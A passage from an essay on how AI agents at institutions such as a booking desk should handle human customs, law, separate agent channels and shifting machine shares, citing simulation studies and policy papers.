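One objection to conforming is that some customs are bad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. If the clerks habitually put familiar clients ahead of strangers, a conforming agent would learn to exploit that or to put up with it. An agent can also learn from the wrong people, as the chatbot Tay did when a coordinated group of users taught it to say offensive things. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm at once but act on it only after tests.

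A more basic problem is that customs rely on limits that only people have. By custom, clients may ask how their booking is going, and a person might ask twice. An agent that asked every minute would send 1,440 enquiries a day, all of a kind that the custom permits. To conform, an agent therefore has to match how often people do something as well as what they do.

### Helping everyone unasked

Neither law nor custom requires drivers to close every gap, and flow smoothing uses that freedom to steady the traffic behind. An agent at the booking desk has similar freedom. It could list three acceptable times in a single request, cancel promptly when plans change and avoid the Monday morning rush. The staff and other clients would benefit without changing what they do, and the extra patience would barely inconvenience the agent's owner.

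An action can help when a few agents take it but do harm when they all do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed this with simulated commuters, copies of a small GPT model, who chose between two identical roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

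When 50 agents received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but they rarely did. Most seemed to expect the others to switch.

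In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to some agents and the previous day's travel times to the rest.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

About 70% of the agents given only the travel times chose the road that had been emptier, which was too many. Almost none of the warned agents chose it, so a few warned agents balanced the group, but a large number left too few on that road.

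This is also a problem for universalization. Warning a quarter of the agents helps but warning all of them does harm, so a crude version of the test would forbid something useful. Applying the test to a policy that every agent could follow, such as choosing at random, solves this. If all 50 agents had tossed a coin each morning, journeys would have averaged 60.8 minutes, shorter than under any of the messages. If an action helps only when a small share of a fleet takes it, a designer can likewise write that share into the policy that every agent follows.

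### Does an unasked improvement need consent?

An automated car has no way to get permission from the drivers behind it before smoothing their traffic. Human drivers also change speed without permission, and requiring consent for every effect on other people would rule out driving altogether. This is a good argument for letting agents do helpful things that any participant is free to do.

The case for adjusting agents to change how a whole system behaves becomes weaker as the number of agents grows. A company that does this with thousands of agents has influence like a regulator's, and it also chooses what counts as an improvement. Leibo and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, but only when nobody ends up worse off. They are uneasy even about this, and describe a law requiring AI systems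 to reprimand people for impolite speech as relatively dystopian. A company has no electoral mandate, so it should at least meet Sunstein's condition.

A group's average journey time doesn't show who bears the delay. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups in which people and agents shared the roads. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The whole group averaged about 71 minutes, well below the 95 minutes for a group made up only of agents. But the people had gained by taking the road that the agents avoided. If the agents had been working for clients, those clients would have borne nearly all of the delay.

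Consent seems unnecessary when an improvement involves only what anyone is free to do, leaves no group worse off and is easy to notice and reverse. Offering three possible times at the booking desk meets these conditions. Arranging swaps among other clients' bookings to reduce the average wait does not, because some clients would be moved to a worse slot. Researchers have used bots to influence who works with whom in order to raise cooperation, but an employer who did the same should ask the staff first, however good the results.

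### Keeping to written rules

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. The case is strongest in government, where an official who wants something illegal done has usually needed other people to do it, and some of them may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that protection.

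They also argue that law is a more legitimate source of limits than a developer's own values. Elected representatives make the law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, while ethics has no equivalent of a court. A developer's employees are a narrow group whose values many users don't share.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not demand that AI agents obey every law. They consider it far more important that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. They also worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country, so they suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such cases.

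A stricter policy, requiring agents to obey every written rule to the letter, would face more serious objections. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Rules that officials seldom enforce could start to have effects that legislators never intended. Designers would also have to choose whether agents follow a law's wording or its purpose when the two differ.

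The booking desk example shows the opposite weakness, which is that written rules leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws made for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. No rule forbids sending ten requests, so an agent guided only by written rules would be free to send them, which is why law works better as a minimum than as a complete guide.

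### Giving agents their own channels

Institutions could also keep agents apart from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent channels, which separate agents' traffic with a digital service from other traffic, much as a guest Wi-Fi network separates visitors' devices. If a malicious program spread between agents, the service could close their channel and keep serving people. It could also apply special rules there, such as allowing an agent's mistakes to be undone.

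At the booking desk, such a channel could accept one open request per client and answer enquiries automatically. An agent that checked every minute would then take up no staff time.

The hard part is getting agents to use the channel meant for them. Chan and colleagues suggest strict limits on how often anyone can use the human channel and looser limits on the agent channel. In early 2025, they noted that a simpler channel appealed because agents struggled with websites designed for people, but warned that this advantage might not last.

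A separate channel for agents would miss machine-written text that people submit themselves. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other reputable sources linked a surge in demand to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand through the ordinary channel.

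Separation can also produce two classes of service. If the agents' channel is faster, the good slots will be gone before clients without an agent can book them. People would also see less of what agents do. Leibo and colleagues warn that norms among machines could drift away from human values if people have no way to express disapproval. An agent channel therefore needs records that outsiders can inspect, and some slots must be reserved for the human channel.

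The four positions are partly compatible. An agent can obey the law, follow the custom of making one request, make that request easy to handle, and send it through a special channel if there is one. The positions conflict mainly when a custom is illegal, or when agents become so common that following human custom starts to do more harm than good.

### Why half is not a natural trigger

Agents shouldn't switch from human conventions to their own just because they have become the majority, since nothing in particular happens at 50%. If participants meet at random, then, as with cars in random order, a machine share of *p* means that *p*² of encounters are between two machines and 2*p*(1 − *p*) are between a machine and a person.

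| Machine share | Two machines | A machine and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 71% | 50% | 41% | 8% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

At a machine share of 30%, only 9% of encounters are between machines, and these encounters don't reach half of the total until the machine share is about 71%. Mixed encounters are most common at a share of exactly 50%, so that is when people most need to understand what machines are doing, and it is the worst time for machines to switch to their own conventions.

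Mixed encounters become rarer after that, but they make up more of each remaining person's encounters. At a machine share of 90%, nine in ten of a person's encounters are with machines, so the remaining people need human-readable behaviour nearly every time they deal with anyone. A designer who looked only at the total number of mixed encounters might overlook this need.

The share *p* also has to measure activity. If 10% of participants are agents and each is ten times as active as a person, agents account for about 53% of the activity. The tipping point of a convention can also be above or below half.

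### What should trigger a change

Agents might change their behavior according to the mix of encounters in a particular place. That mix can justify special conventions for machines in one warehouse or market long before the rest of the country needs them. But a low share of encounters between agents and people is a poor reason to drop human customs, because people may have given up and gone elsewhere.

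Correlated behaviour can cause trouble at a much lower share of agents. In the mixed groups that Ezaki and colleagues tested, traffic was split less evenly between the roads as the share of agents rose, while twelve all-human groups stayed close to an even split. The size of the effect depends on the model. Two other model families reacted to the warning in the same direction but did not lock onto one road, and the first model did not fully lock onto one when its reasoning mode was on. An institution therefore has to run group tests on the agents it actually receives, and act when their choices start to coincide much more than people's do.

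Load on human staff can become a problem even earlier. If the booking desk can handle 150 requests a day, it can cope with five agents that send ten each but not with six, so it is overloaded once 6% of clients use such agents. A desk that could handle 1,200 would cope even if every client had one. Similarly, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that when agents competed for a limited resource, whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to population. An institution can work out this ratio before any agents arrive.

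Public services already show signs of this strain. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, saw 55% more cases in 2025 and attributed much of the rise to AI-generated claims. The researchers caution that their method cannot prove that AI caused the surges. They also distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their complexity. A limit of one request per client would barely help the booking desk if each request ran to ten pages.

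Requests to an institution can increase without any misuse. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because reporting a problem had become easier. Schmitz and colleagues add that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain difficult procedures because they keep claims down. If agents help people claim what the law already entitles them to, hiring staff or simplifying the forms is a better response than imposing fees or limits, which work faster but also keep out people with valid claims. When a desk is overloaded, agents should send fewer requests for the same need, and the institution should find out how many of the needs are real.

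The loss of human practice is harder to measure. If clerks always use software to handle bookings, they may be unable to take over when it fails, and new clerks will have nobody to learn from. An office could check by running the desk without agents for one day each year and comparing the results across years. If the results decline, agents should leave some of the work to people and keep to customs that people can follow. Loss of practice is therefore a reason against moving to machine conventions, even though a high machine share usually causes it.

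The remaining possible reason for agents to change their behaviour is a decision by whoever legitimately sets the rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents form a society only if they share rules about what they may do and how to settle conflicts, and it expects the platform that hosts them to impose these rules. A platform with the power to do this may not have the right to, especially if its clients have nowhere else to go. Leibo and colleagues consider a powerful organisation's decisions legitimate if the less powerful people they affect regard them as appropriate, and disclosing which norms an AI system has been designed to follow can help.

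Waiting for a decision also has drawbacks, because institutions can be slow or captured by one group. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that the rules agents work under need continual adaptation, and acknowledges that little is known about how agents respond to them. An institution could reduce the delay by deciding in advance what to measure and committing to a review when any measurement passes a set level.

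Restraint should be treated differently from new freedoms because it affects different people. An agent that sends fewer requests because the staff are overloaded disadvantages only its own client, so it needs no permission, but an agent that stops following a custom people rely on shifts a burden onto them. Encounter mix, correlation, load and lost practice can each justify immediate restraint, but only a legitimate decision should release agents from human custom.

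### Does a majority of actions give anyone a claim?

If agents come to carry out most of the actions in an institution, their owners could argue that conventions exist for those who use them. At a machine share of 90%, four in five encounters involve no person, and making all of them follow a human custom would waste a great deal of time and money. People would bear this waste, since every agent works for somebody.

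The owners could add that nobody voted for most human customs. According to Leibo and colleagues, people reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent, so those who act most often have always had the most influence over it. Demanding a mandate from agents' owners would therefore hold them to a stricter standard than the one applied to people.

The main reply is that actions shouldn't count as votes, because an agent can easily take many of them. When ten of the booking desk's 100 clients use agents that send ten requests each, those ten clients account for 100 of the 190 requests, which is a majority. Similarly, a few high-frequency traders accounted for a large part of the volume in the E-mini market. Chan and colleagues describe a related abuse, the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. They propose ways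 to link each agent to a real person or company, which would let an institution count clients instead of requests.

The comparison with human custom is also weaker than it looks. A custom that grew up among thousands of people had to be tolerable to most of them, because they all had to live with it. But one company can give its agents a convention in an afternoon, and its employees may never use the booking desk. A group doesn't need to be large to change a convention, since committed minorities have done so in experiments. If being able to change a convention gave a group the right to change it, those minorities would have that right too.

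Agents have no better claim than their owners to write the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and a duty to follow rules does not include a right to write them. Giving agents property rights as well, as some participants at the 2025 workshop wanted, would not change this, because owning property does not entitle anyone to set the terms on which other people book an appointment.

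A majority of people has a much stronger claim. If 60 of the 100 clients use agents and want the desk to adopt a format that only software can read, the office has a good reason to make that format the default. It counts each client once, however many requests their agents send. The office should still keep a way for the other 40 to book, even if that makes every agent's booking a little slower.
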